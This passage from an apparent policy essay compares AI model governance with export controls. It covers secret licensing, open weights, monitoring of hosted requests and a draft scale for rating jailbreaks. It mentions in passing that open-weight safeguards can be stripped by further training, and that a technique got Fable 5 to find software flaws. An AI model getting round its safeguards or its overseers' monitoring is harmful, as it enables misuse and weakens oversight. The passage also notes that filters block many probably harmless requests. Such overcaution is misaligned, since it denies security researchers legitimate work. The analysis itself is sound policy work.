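If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable, such as published rules and predictable decisions. A university exporting a laboratory instrument can look up the rule, apply, and predict the answer. The administration reportedly finished its framework for AI models in early August but kept it secret, and in October it was still unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). China, by contrast, openly requires companies to complete a security assessment and registration before offering a model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. Anthropic wants the government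 to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Members of Congress have proposed such laws, but none had passed by early December 2026.

### What carries over badly

Older controls rely on dangerous items being hard to copy. Someone who reads a published virus paper still needs a laboratory, materials and skill to use it, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on rented computers the same day and remove its safeguards with further training. The day after the June directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2, which it advertised as free from borders and which no American licence could recall. Tech Policy Press published an argument that government safety reviews should also cover open models, since reviews achieve little if a model that fails one stays available. But a ban would mostly stop law-abiding companies.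 Khawam thinks export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points, which have to come before publication.

General abilities are hard to sort into permitted and forbidden uses. The Amazon researchers' technique made Fable 5 find flaws in software, which both attackers and defenders of computer systems need to do. Anthropic's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so they also hinder legitimate security researchers. The company and several partners are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability each one unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily somebody could discover it. These criteria resemble Tucker's for the risk of misuse, and reviewers may disagree about how to apply them for the same reasons.

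A company that hosts an AI model on its own computers can see every request, whereas a firm that exports a fermenter rarely sees how it is used. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks. This gives it far better evidence of end use than most exporters have, but reduces customers' privacy. Monitoring requests may also be the only effective way to control what a model produces, since a foreign adversary can get useful code from a hosted model without obtaining its weights.

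Developers lose the advantage of being able to monitor use when the customer controls the system. The Department of War's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores. When people download a model's weights, the developer may not even know who they are. Companies can therefore monitor ordinary subscribers closely, but not armies or people who run the models on their own computers.
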